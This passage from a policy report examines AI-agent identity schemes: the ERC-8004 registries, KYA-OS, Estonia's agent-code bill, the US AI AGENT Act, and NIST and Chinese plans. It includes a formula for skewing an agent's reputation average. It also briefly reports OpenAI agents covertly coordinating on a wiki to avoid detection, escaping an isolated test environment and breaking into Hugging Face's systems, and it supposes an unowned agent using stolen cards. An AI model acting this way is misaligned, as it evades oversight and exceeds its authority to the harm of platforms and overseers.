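The owner of an agent registers it by sending a transaction from a digital wallet. The Identity Registry assigns the agent the next number in sequence and issues a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item, to record who owns that number. The owner can link the number to a file that describes the agent, its services and the address for payments, or leave the link empty.

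Anyone may register, and the price is essentially the blockchain's transaction fee (gas), which varies with the network and how busy it is. These fees can be very low. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of faking or ruining an agent's reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the BNB Smart Chain and Base networks. Registration is a different operation and may cost more, but owners can register in bulk, and one transaction on Ethereum created 182 agents.

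Registration shows that somebody controlled a certain wallet, but anyone can create a wallet without giving a name, so it doesn't identify a person. The registration file has no verified field for a principal. An investigator might trace the wallet's money to an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, but the register wouldn't provide that link.

The owner can also sell the NFT. Customer feedback is attached to the agent's number, so the buyer gets the agent's reputation too, and a fraudster may be able to buy a trusted identity instead of stealing one. The registry clears the old payment address on a transfer, which protects the seller's income but doesn't warn customers that the agent has a new owner.

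### Placeholders and duplicates

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
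| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Going by these percentages, roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations (7%) had a valid file with a service listed. The others may include real agents whose owners filled in the form badly, but many were empty placeholders. Owners who hadn't added a link within a day rarely did so later.

Bulk registration explains much of the Ethereum total. 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Some bulk registration is innocent. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses, as a platform might when registering agents for its customers.

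Counting wallets on BNB Smart Chain doesn't show how many people are behind its agents. Ownership there looked widely spread, with very little bulk registration and the top 1% of wallets holding only 12.1% of agents. But among agents with a usable description, 85.2% used one of two templates. Many different people may have used the same popular product, or a few people may have used many wallets. The registry doesn't record who owners are, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

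Registrations kept growing, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 from 321,100 addresses across 16 networks, in figures that run to 1 September 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 324,450 of them. The paper finds two patterns that inflate the totals. In one, many wallets register the same agent, which is consistent with "airdrop farming", where people open extra wallets to collect free tokens from new projects. In the other, one wallet registers many agents. A limit on registrations per wallet would catch only the second pattern.

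*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity. These findings point to inflated numbers more than to fraud, since an unused entry harms nobody. But they also mean that a shop learns almost nothing from an agent's registration.

### A reputation for a few cents

ERC-8004 also has a Reputation Registry, where customers can rate agents. The contract stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything.

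A single reviewer can also outweigh all the others. Scores have no sensible maximum or minimum, and the contract's summary function takes a plain average of the reviews selected. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* by submitting:

score = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

Suppose Pagefinder has nine reviews averaging 90, and a competitor wants to lower that average to 10. The competitor submits a score of −710 (10 × 10 − 9 × 90). The ten scores now add up to 100, for an average of 10. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

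The standard's designers knew that unfiltered averages were unsafe. They require software to choose which reviewers to count, and expect independent services to identify the trustworthy ones. Xiong and colleagues found that these services didn't yet exist. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 of the 76 reviewers looked like members of Sybil groups, and they had affected the displayed reputations of 81.4% of rated agents.

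A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on these networks by May. A related standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), would provide some of the material for it. It specifies checks on an agent's image, program code, website, wallet and blockchain contract. Each check gives a risk score from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst, and the overall score is the average of those that apply.

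These checks could catch a broken website or a wallet linked to known thefts, but none identifies a person. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious problem. An agent that scores 10 on four checks and 90 on its wallet gets 26 overall, which is "moderate" risk under the standard, although 90 on its own would be "critical".

### KYA-OS and MetaComp's framework

Vouched, an identity-verification company, gave its agent identity framework to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, in March 2026. The group renamed it Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), though it is a specification, not an operating system. The specification gives agents identifiers that work without a central registry and signed statements of what a user has allowed them to do. It is therefore similar to the delegation tokens of 2025.

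The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* sets out three levels of KYA-OS. Level 1 uses identifiers from ordinary login systems. Level 2 adds the full signed delegation and support for revocation, and level 3 adds permanent audit records. A shop would need to ask which level an agent meets, because a level 1 agent could be called "KYA-OS compliant" even though nobody can cancel its permission through the standard. Vouched and the foundation have demonstrated agents buying things for verified customers, and a task force is still refining the specification.

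MetaComp, a Singapore financial company, published its StableX Know Your Agent framework in April 2026. It is a set of policies for financial institutions, covering an agent from deployment to retirement. Blockhead's *Singapore's MetaComp Rolls Out AI Agent Governance Framework for Financial Institutions, Regulators* (2026) describes four pillars, which include identity and registration, permissions, and the monitoring of behaviour.

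The last pillar covers dealings between agents and, according to Claw Times, extends the Travel Rule, an international standard under which firms that transfer cryptocurrency pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. This could help against anonymous agents if firms refused transfers without verified names. MetaComp says it consulted the government agency behind Singapore's general framework for AI agents, but that doesn't make its own framework official.

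### Where ordinary KYC still does the work

When Maria's agent buys a book, the strongest evidence of who is paying is the identity check her bank did when she opened her account, usually several years earlier. The card network's token and a card payment under an AP2 mandate both lead back to that account, so police who want her name will probably get it from the bank.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, but not what she told her agent to do. An agent can hold a valid login and a genuine token and still buy something she never approved. Mandates and agent registries help to address this problem, but they do much less to identify a principal the bank hasn't already identified.

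An agent with no principal would therefore find the bank account harder to get than the agent credentials. It doesn't need Visa's approval if it can become a customer of Pagefinder, whose agent is already approved. With a stolen card and an email address, it could ask Pagefinder to shop on its behalf. The bookshop would see a trusted agent and might relax its own fraud checks. Visa requires Pagefinder to authenticate the user's instructions, so whether this worked would depend on how well Pagefinder knows its customers. The agent could also avoid the scheme and pose as a human customer on the bookshop's website.

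A check on the human at the time of payment would be harder to pass. Examples are Sumsub's liveness test and x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets a website request evidence of who authorised an agent. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Proof verifies people to IAL2, the middle of the three levels in NIST's identity guidelines. These checks would stop an agent that had only a stolen card number, but not one that had paid somebody to appear on camera.

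These checks also take away some of the convenience of using an agent. Maria uses one so that she doesn't have to attend to every purchase, and if she has to show her face each time, she may as well buy the book herself. Shops will probably reserve such checks for large or suspicious payments, so an anonymous agent could still make many small payments.

An agent with an ERC-8004 identity and a cryptocurrency wallet may not need a bank. A later section covers how much it could buy without one.

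## Estonia's agent code bill

Estonia checks every resident's identity and gives them an eleven-digit personal code. Residents can log in to public services and sign documents with an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. In 2026 the government set out to extend this system to AI agents.

The plan shrank between June and November. It began as an identity for agents acting for people, companies and organisations, with limits on what each agent could do. By October it was a single code that a private individual could choose to register. No service would have to recognise the code, and nobody had worked out how an agent would prove that a code was its own.

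### From "AI ID codes" to one agent code

The proposal came from Eesti.ai, an advisory board of technology entrepreneurs set up by Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who backed the proposal in June. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes "AI ID codes" that would let a user decide whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit. In a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), Michal called such a code "an AI personal identification code".

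Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*, a Croatian report that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, says that an agent in Estonia cannot legally log in, sign or take responsibility as itself, so it has to borrow a person's entire digital identity. The limits address this problem. The report adds that Michal gave no start date and did not explain who would be liable if an agent with its own code made a mistake.

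Several lawyers disliked the idea. One, Peeter Mõtsküla, wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". By September the plan to give agents personal codes had been dropped. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Anni Lehari said that the announcement had been a communications tactic and that the important thing was being able to link an agent to the person it acts for. Estonians' trust in the digital state rests on the personal code, and she did not want to attach the code to a technology that might look very different in two years.

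Lehari leads Aruait, also called Reason Reserve, a project at the Information System Authority (RIA), which looks after the government's digital platforms. She does not run the bill, but the minister responsible for it, Liina Vahtras, took the same position in October. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, Vahtras described an "agent code" as an additional code that people register for themselves, so that a service can distinguish them from the machine acting for them. The codes would go into a central database. Earlier plans would have let companies register agents and let one person register several, but the ministry dropped both. Vahtras wanted to see how the simple version worked first.

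The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), it would amend the Public Information Act. The Russian-language business report *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) lists two purposes for the code: to show clearly whether a person or an agent acted, and to guarantee that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. The bill still needed approval from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. Vahtras had said in October that the ministry would revise the draft, so the version the cabinet approved may differ from the one critics had read.

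### What the code would do in a public service

Suppose Kadri wants an agent to do her tax return. Today she can log in with Smart-ID and let the agent take over. According to ERR's *Eksperdid peavad ohtlikuks riigi plaani registreerida AI-agente*, one e-resident, a foreigner to whom Estonia has issued a digital identity, has said publicly that he uses Anthropic's Claude this way. It deals with the tax authority and his bank accounts without him visiting their websites, and he enters Smart-ID codes only when he needs to. If Kadri does the same, the tax authority's records will show that she did everything herself. The agent can probably also open anything she can while she is logged in.

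In a complete system, the agent would log in with its own credential, and the tax authority would look up the agent code, find Kadri's name and see what she allows. The agent could read her income data and fill in the return, but Kadri would have to sign it. The log would show which steps the agent took.

RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* separates three permissions that a borrowed login gives all at once: retrieving information, performing actions, and approving or signing. An agent that has one of them should not automatically get the next. Estonia's Pääsuke system already manages people's and companies' rights to represent others in connected services, so it should be fairly easy to record that a person has delegated something, though connecting that record to a particular piece of software is harder.

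Little of the complete system is in the bill.

| Part of the system | Where it stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A code that links software to a person | In the bill |
| Ending a registration | In the October draft, whose register would record who had ended one |
| Looking up who is behind a code | Promised by the minister, but the October draft gave services no access to the register |
| A credential that proves the code is the agent's own | No design yet; a technical working group was studying it |
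| Limits such as "view only" or a maximum payment | Announced in June; the October draft's register had no field for them |
| A record of what the agent did | RIA plans to test this in one service |

According to RIA, the agent code initiative deals with how Kadri grants authority, and Aruait deals with how the tax authority checks it. Aruait has a budget of €1 million. RIA says it will run until April 2028, while ERR News says the end of that year. Estonia has about 800 direct public services for Aruait to cover, and Lehari said the state had neither an overview of how AI might operate within them nor a secure way to allow it. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Kadri may have a code long before the tax authority can enforce a limit on it.

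### Gaps in the October draft

In *TI-agentidele "isikukoodide" andmise eelnõu on täiesti toores*, the lawyer Sten Tikerpe found that the draft did not match the ministry's explanatory notes. The draft defined a digital identity as a "permanent and unique identifier" that lets software plan or carry out actions for a person. The notes described it as an identifier in one place, a technical tool in another, and elsewhere as something that can conclude contracts. That last description is hard to reconcile with Vahtras's assurance that agents will get no identity of their own.

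The draft left the identifier out of its list of what the register would hold. The list covered the name and personal code of whoever had registered or ended a digital identity, and any restriction on that person's legal capacity. On a literal reading, the register would show that Kadri had an agent code but not what the code was.

The draft also did not say how anyone would tie a code to a particular agent. If Kadri uses one agent for her taxes and another for her phone bill, she could presumably give both the same code. The tax authority would then know that some software was acting for Kadri, but would not notice if it was the wrong agent.

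Tikerpe's most serious objections concern access and legal effect. The draft gave nobody outside the register a right to consult it, and it did not say that a service may rely on its entries. The notes described the register as merely informative, yet also claimed that it could establish the link between a code and a person. A service that trusted a wrong entry would therefore bear the risk. Tikerpe asks why any service would then give an agent more access than it gives a guest.

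A competent redraft could fix all of this, and the ministry may have produced one by 12 November. But Tikerpe argues that the fix has to be in the law itself, because the ministry cannot create rights of access or legal effect later in the database's regulations.

### Registration without authentication

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism. It called the text deficient and contradictory, and said adopting it would be dangerous and would not achieve its aims. Its main technical objection, as development manager Arne Ansper told ERR News, was that "registration alone gives us nothing" unless the agent also gets a strong tool for authentication or signing.

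Kadri's personal code is not secret. The tax authority uses it to tell her apart from other people named Kadri, and she uses her ID card and PIN to prove that she is the one logging in. Somebody who knows only the code can't open her tax records. An agent code without a credential would be like a personal code without the card, because anyone who saw it in a log file could quote it.

Ansper's claim is only slightly too strong, because an unproven code might still do a little good. If Kadri logged in with Smart-ID and had the agent state its code, the log would label the agent's actions, which could help her work out later who had entered the wrong income. But a box marked "software is acting for me" would be nearly as useful and wouldn't need a national register. Either way, the agent would still have all of Kadri's powers.

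He also warned that the missing credential must be as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. If it were weaker and people granted it all their powers, Estonia would lower the security of the whole system, because an attacker could target Kadri's agent instead of her card.

This standard will be difficult to meet. Kadri's key is in her ID card's chip, and she memorises the PIN. An agent that works while she is asleep needs both the key and whatever unlocks it, quite possibly on the same server, where a thief could take both. Limits on what the agent can do would make this weakness easier to accept, because a credential that can only fill in a tax return doesn't need to be as strong as one that can sell her flat. Since those limits are missing, the agent's credential has to be as strong as Kadri's own.

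Vahtras replied that legal and technical working groups were operating in parallel, and that the ministry did not yet know what the technical solution would be. If the technical group found that giving agents their own authentication and signing was too complicated or expensive, Vahtras said, the amended law would go unused and harm nobody. This is a fair defence of the bill as harmless, but in making it Vahtras concedes Ansper's point about the bill's usefulness, because Estonia could end up with a legal basis for codes that no agent can prove it holds. The cabinet's promise that agents' actions will be safe and controllable depends entirely on the technical solution, which may never exist.

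### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) likes the bill's general direction but asked the government not to proceed with it in its current form. Its president, Ats Albre, gave the example of an entrepreneur who tells an agent to send data to Statistics Estonia, the national statistics office. He thought it was not clear enough who would be responsible for what, and wanted certainty that the human would be responsible. He said an owner is still responsible if a dog makes a mess and a robot vacuum cleaner spreads it around the house.

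Lehari said in September that the person would remain responsible, even if an agent obtained something as significant as a building permit on its own. She compared this to a company, where authority passes to a legal entity but people, such as the accountant or the board, still answer for what it does. She added that she was not qualified to judge whether the comparison works for agents.

The agent code could make the question more pressing. Now, if Kadri's agent logs in as Kadri and declares the wrong income, the record shows that Kadri declared it, and she will have trouble arguing otherwise. With an agent code, the record shows that software did it, so she might say that she never told it to. The clearer record is useful to everyone, but it gives her this new excuse unless the law states that what is done under her code counts as done by her.

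Tikerpe points out that the draft referred to software acting for a person (*inimese eest*), which is different from acting in a person's name (*inimese nimel*). A representative who acts in Kadri's name, within the authority she gave, normally binds her. It is less clear whether software that acts "for" her does. Albre's own example also fits the draft poorly, because his entrepreneur would be reporting business data and the draft no longer let companies register agents.

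### No ministry approved it in time

The ministry gave other departments little time to comment. Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) puts the consultation at 12 days, and Tikerpe at ten, ending on 22 October. By the deadline no ministry had approved the draft, and the only approval had come from the Government Office, which serves the prime minister who announced the plan. The ministries' silence did not mean they opposed the bill, and the cabinet approved it three weeks later, but Vahtras had no ministry's support from the consultation to cite against her critics.

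According to ERR, the Competition Authority could not support the bill because nobody had assessed the economic risks of creating the codes and offering them to e-residents. The Data Protection Inspectorate objected to the lack of analysis of the risks to personal data. IT specialists complained that the drafters had misused technical terms.

The ministry also drafted the bill without first publishing a statement of intent setting out the problem and the possible solutions. Estonian ministries normally have to publish one, but can omit it in limited cases, including justified urgency. Tikerpe argues that wanting to be the first country with such a law does not make the bill urgent. He says the ministry relied on a "thorough legal analysis" that the public had not seen and on wide consultation, including panel discussions at a festival in August. He adds that several experts from those panels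 seemed baffled by the result.

Vahtras called the costs to the state minimal, but Tikerpe found that the ministry itself expected costs for the state and for private services that chose to take part, though its documents gave no figure for either. The documents also mentioned a registration fee of unknown size, but nobody had drafted the legal change it required. Dauri Kivipuur, in *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, calls it irresponsible to spend officials' time on a "just in case" experiment while the state has a large budget deficit. The minister may be right that a small voluntary register is cheap, but changing hundreds of services to check it would cost much more.

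Vahtras wanted the law ready by the end of the year because, in her view, legal changes often hold up large innovations. That would be a good argument for a bill that settled the legal questions, but the October draft did not cover access to the register or the legal effect of its entries. If Tikerpe is right that only a law can supply these, Parliament would have to change the law again before any service could use the codes, and the early start would have saved little time.

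### A code that nobody has to use

Vahtras's broadest answer to her critics was that the code is voluntary. "It creates no obligation for anyone," she told ERR News, whether a service or an individual. That addresses the fear that the state will make people use agents or deal with them, but it also limits what the code can achieve.

The people most likely to register are those in Kadri's position, who want an agent's help without giving it access to everything. If services eventually enforce limits, she will be much better off than she is today. A thief who breaks into her agent would get a credential that can only fill in one form, and she could cancel it without replacing her ID card. Building on the national identity system helps because the state already knows who Kadri is, so an agent code would identify her directly.

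Anyone who doesn't register can go on as before. An agent that uses Kadri's Smart-ID login will still look like Kadri, so the tax authority can't assume that a user without a code is human. The authority could forbid agents to use human logins, but the bill wouldn't help it detect agents that do.

An agent with no principal could not register, since registration starts with a person's national identity, but it would have little reason to try. If it had stolen somebody's Smart-ID, it could log in with that person's full powers and would gain nothing from a code that labelled it as software. Estonian services also don't cover most of the places where such an agent might operate. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, claims that OpenAI agents used a German programmers' wiki as a message board from May 2026, making 15,000 edits and sharing tips on how to avoid detection, according to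 ERR News. OpenAI said it could not respond in substance because it had not seen the group's report. If the claim is true, an Estonian agent code would have made no difference, because the agents were trying not to be noticed.

The code could make it a little easier for people to rent out their identities. Few people would rent out a Smart-ID that can sign a loan agreement in their name. An agent code that could do only one thing, such as open an account with a particular service, would be much safer to lend, just as it is safer to give to an honest agent. The rule of one code per person would at least limit how many codes could be rented out.

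## Registration and disclosure in US, Chinese and EU rules

Estonia would offer people a code that no service has to accept. A bill in the US Senate would go further by giving a company's agents a right to use the country's largest online platforms if the company registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. China is planning standards for agent identifiers but hasn't settled how an agent would prove that an identifier is its own. The EU requires some AI systems to disclose to people that they are AI, but it keeps no register of agents.

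### Custodial user agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. It is mainly a competition bill. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces the idea to a 1968 decision that made America's telephone monopolies let customers attach their own equipment. The worry now is that a company such as Amazon could allow only its own shopping assistant on its site, and that the assistant might then put Amazon's interests ahead of the customer's.

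The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to "custodial user agents", which it defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf. The authorisation has to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't require AI, so a simple script that reorders a product every month could qualify. But an agent that nobody has authorised falls outside the definition, however capable it is, so the bill's duties don't apply to it.

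A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can all count. The draft would presumably cover the biggest online marketplaces but not Maria's bookshop. It would probably also exclude companies that rent computing power to businesses, because it is limited to consumer-facing services.

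### Registering with the FTC

Suppose Pagefinder wants its shopping agent to buy books for Maria on a marketplace with 80 million US customers. The marketplace must provide an interface for agents, and Pagefinder has to register before its agent uses that interface. Pagefinder registers itself as a provider and doesn't have to register each running copy of the agent, so one registration could cover a million copies. This avoids the difficulty of registering agents that exist for a few seconds.

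A person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so a student who wrote her own shopping agent would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use the marketplace's interface.

The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft makes registration a condition of access, but it doesn't expressly make Pagefinder wait for the evaluation. Unless the FTC's rules closed this gap, a fraudster could falsely attest to meeting the terms and operate for months before anybody checked. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the registry as one of "trusted, secure AI agents", but that description would be premature for agents registered only on their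 provider's word.

The draft doesn't list what a registration must contain. The FTC would have to decide that, along with how to check the answers, and would probably ask for a company's legal name and address. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft contains no such duty. The closest provision directs the FTC to make sure that a request on a user's behalf is "a verifiable request". The marketplace could verify that the holder of Maria's account authorised the agent without knowing who Maria is. If it had only ever checked her email address, the FTC registry wouldn't add anything to that.

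Certification would be optional. A provider with a certificate in good standing would be presumed to comply with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. A certifier could not belong to a single provider or platform, or get more than half its revenue from one. All of its revenue could still come from the companies it certifies, as with TRUSTe, which issued privacy certificates carelessly to companies that paid it.

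### Duties that come with registration

Pagefinder's agent would owe Maria something close to the duties a lawyer owes a client. It could not recommend the more expensive edition in order to earn Pagefinder a commission. It would have to follow her directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm and take the care a prudent person would. It could use her data only for the service she asked for, so Pagefinder couldn't sell her reading history or use it for advertising. Maria could not sign these protections away, even if Pagefinder put a waiver in its terms of service.

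The agent also could not pass the traveller's authority to another company's AI system without her express and specific permission. Booking the flight from Lisbon to Oslo could involve several helpers on different companies' models, and she might have to approve each company. This would keep it clear who is responsible at each step, but it would also add to the permission requests that South expects people to approve by reflex.

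The agent would have to record its actions in real time and show Maria the record when she asks. That would help her find out why it bought a $900 atlas. It would help an investigator less, because the draft envisions users being able to tell an agent to delete records, and a user committing fraud could do so.

The FTC could remove a provider from the registry for breaking these duties or for offering an agent that broke them. It could also seek fines, with each affected user counting as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so a provider that sold the data of 1,000 users could face up to about $53 million, although courts often award much less than the maximum. An established company would take such fines seriously, but a fraudster with a shell company and no US assets would lose little more than his registration, and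 the draft has no rule to stop him from immediately registering another company.

### What the provider gets in return

The marketplace would have to let Pagefinder's agent shop, post reviews and change account settings on the same terms as Maria. It could charge for unusually heavy use, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost and risk. It could also set privacy and security standards, which it would file with the FTC for publication.

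If the marketplace refused Pagefinder under those standards, it would have to give its reasons to Pagefinder and the FTC. Pagefinder would then have time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, while the marketplace kept the agent out. Pagefinder could appeal to the FTC, which could order the marketplace to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the marketplace had submitted.

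At present a shop can ask an agent to identify itself and then turn it away, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse in September. With a right of access, agents would lose much less by identifying themselves honestly, at least on the biggest platforms.

The same right would make a registered provider's credentials more valuable to a thief. Someone who stole the key Pagefinder uses to prove its status could approach every covered platform as a provider it was legally bound to deal with, though he would still need individual customers' authority to access their accounts. The draft handles the cancellation of stolen authority better than Web Bot Auth does. It would require the FTC to create a way to pass on users' revocations promptly, and it calls for technical standards that make revocation take effect in real time, but both would have to be developed first.

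### Agents that don't want the benefit

The draft lets a platform refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but doesn't require it to. According to CyberScoop, the FTC could deregister a provider but could not bar platforms from dealing with one that fails the standards. A platform could apparently keep serving an unregistered agent it found profitable, though the provider would be breaking the law if the agent used the covered interface.

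The bill's larger gap concerns ordinary websites. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. Perplexity's Comet works in roughly this way, and in August the Ninth Circuit held that the person accessing Amazon was the user. A provider that disliked the FTC's terms could therefore leave its agent in the browser and have none of the new duties, though the agent might be slower there and the platform might detect and block it.

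Some legitimate companies would also choose the browser, as fraudsters would. A company that gives its agent away and earns its money from targeted advertising would have to change its business model under the bill's data rules. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Providers that didn't want to change could choose not to register. Platforms would then see many unregistered agents run by well-known companies, so they couldn't treat a missing registration as a sign of crime.

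An agent with no principal has even less reason to register. It could create an account on the marketplace's website with an email address and a rented phone number, then behave like a customer. The bill adds no identity check to this process. To get the better interface, the agent could become a customer of Pagefinder, as it could under Visa's scheme, and Pagefinder's registration would cover it.

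Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced the bill, but the registry would have had little effect on it. No customer had authorised OpenAI's agents to deal with a platform, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems instead of asking for access. His separate Secure AI Development Act seems much more relevant, because it would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment.

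The registry might still help indirectly. If nearly every honest provider registered, a marketplace could be stricter with unregistered software without turning away many honest providers. It would first need to recognise that software, and the same problem limits signed web requests.

### Status and criticism

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists it as S. 5051, with Warner as the only named sponsor, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same system of registration, duties and access in the introduced version, so most comments on the June draft still apply. If the bill hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

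Goodman's main criticism of the bill is that the technology isn't ready. The bill relies on records that show what an agent did and why, but models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't yet reliable enough to serve as evidence. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She doesn't think these problems rule out the bill's approach, because the government could help improve auditing, but the government would need the institutions to do so.

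This objection is weaker against a duty to keep records than against a duty of loyalty. A provider can log that its agent opened a page at 14:02 and paid $140 without knowing how the model reasons, and an investigator tracing a payment needs little more. To show that the agent was loyal, somebody has to judge whether it chose a book because Maria would like it or because Pagefinder would profit. Goodman adds that customers are often unclear about their own wishes, so an honest misreading can look just like self-dealing.

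She also worries that the registration requirement may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is, since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An administration could use the registry to reward friendly companies or threaten hostile ones, because a provider removed from it would lose its right of access to every large platform. Visa and Cloudflare raise a similar worry as private gatekeepers, but a company can at least look for another card network or proxy, while it would have no alternative to the FTC.

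The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. This could happen even if the agent was properly registered and authenticated. The draft would set up a group of government agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and mistakes, but it doesn't divide the loss between the customer, the hotel and the provider. Warner has separately asked the Treasury how existing law allocates such losses in finance, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

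### NIST's work on agent identity

The bill would give NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist, for several tasks that the registry depends on. These tasks include delegating limited, revocable authority, checking an agent's identity and registration status, and keeping auditable records.

NIST is some way from having these ready. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds sample systems from commercially available products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February to ask what it should work on. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for co-author Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and dropped fixed comment periods. It will instead publish material and review feedback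 as it goes along.

A NIST post based on those comments gives some reason for optimism about the pace. Identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades, so developers can build on existing standards instead of waiting for new ones. This applies best to a company's own agents, because the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. It can solve much of the problem alone by giving each agent separate credentials and narrow permissions.

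The AI AGENT Act concerns a customer's agent that accesses someone else's platform. The first stage of NIST's project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and a registry that accepts self-attestation would not make a stranger's agent trusted. NIST would have to widen the project to meet the bill's deadline.

The FTC registry could record the address of each provider's Web Bot Auth key directory. The marketplace would check the agent's signature against that directory, then check that the FTC still listed the provider. The signature would then identify a company that answers to a regulator, whereas today it may identify only a domain that cost ten dollars. The marketplace would still need a delegation token or something similar to know what Maria had allowed the agent to do.

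NIST's publications on agent identity are voluntary for private companies. They could become binding in practice if the FTC wrote them into its rules or if large customers required them in contracts.

### China's planned identifiers

China's government has set a much larger goal for using agents than for identifying them. Its digital development plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to raise adoption of "next-generation intelligent devices and AI agents" from 40% in 2025 to more than 90% by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. The plan doesn't explain how to calculate that figure, which covers both devices and agents.

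The plan calls for standards on identifiers for AI agents, tests of how mature the technology is, and ways for agents from different makers to work together better. It doesn't yet prescribe how an agent will authenticate itself or how anyone will establish its authority to act for a user. Estonia's October draft also lacked both.

A plan of this kind directs officials' work and doesn't by itself impose duties on companies. The government also issued policy guidance on agents in May, and the latest version of its AI Safety Governance Framework has new provisions on their risks, but neither document is a law. The rules on human-like companion services, which took effect in July, do bind companies, but they don't cover agents in general. The government intends to write broader AI legislation and specific rules for agents, which could make an identifier compulsory.

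China's Cybersecurity Law creates an obstacle for anonymous agents that most Western countries don't have. Since 2017 it has required companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as phone lines, internet access and messaging. An agent that works through one of these accounts can be traced to a registered person, unless somebody stole or rented the account. This requirement may hinder an agent with no principal more than an ID number attached to the agent would.

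Two other parts of the plan could eventually connect agents to people. One is wider use of the national online identity service, in which the state confirms who someone is so that websites don't have to collect the details. The other is mutual recognition between distributed identity systems, in which people hold their own credentials and several organisations can check them. Biometric Update treats both as separate from the agent standards, and the plan apparently doesn't link them.

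If the government did link them, the result would resemble the registration scheme from the August workshop, in which websites see a pseudonym that a third party can trace. But the third party would be the state, which would hold the central record that critics of agent IDs fear. The workshop's safeguard was to allow disclosure only after due process of law, which offers much less protection where courts don't restrain the government.

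China has also begun to identify other kinds of machine. It proposed rules for "digital virtual humans" in April, and a digital ID initiative for humanoid robots followed in May. Robots are easier to identify because a manufacturer can attach a number to each body. Agents can be copied, so the standards for them will have to specify whether copies share an identifier.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

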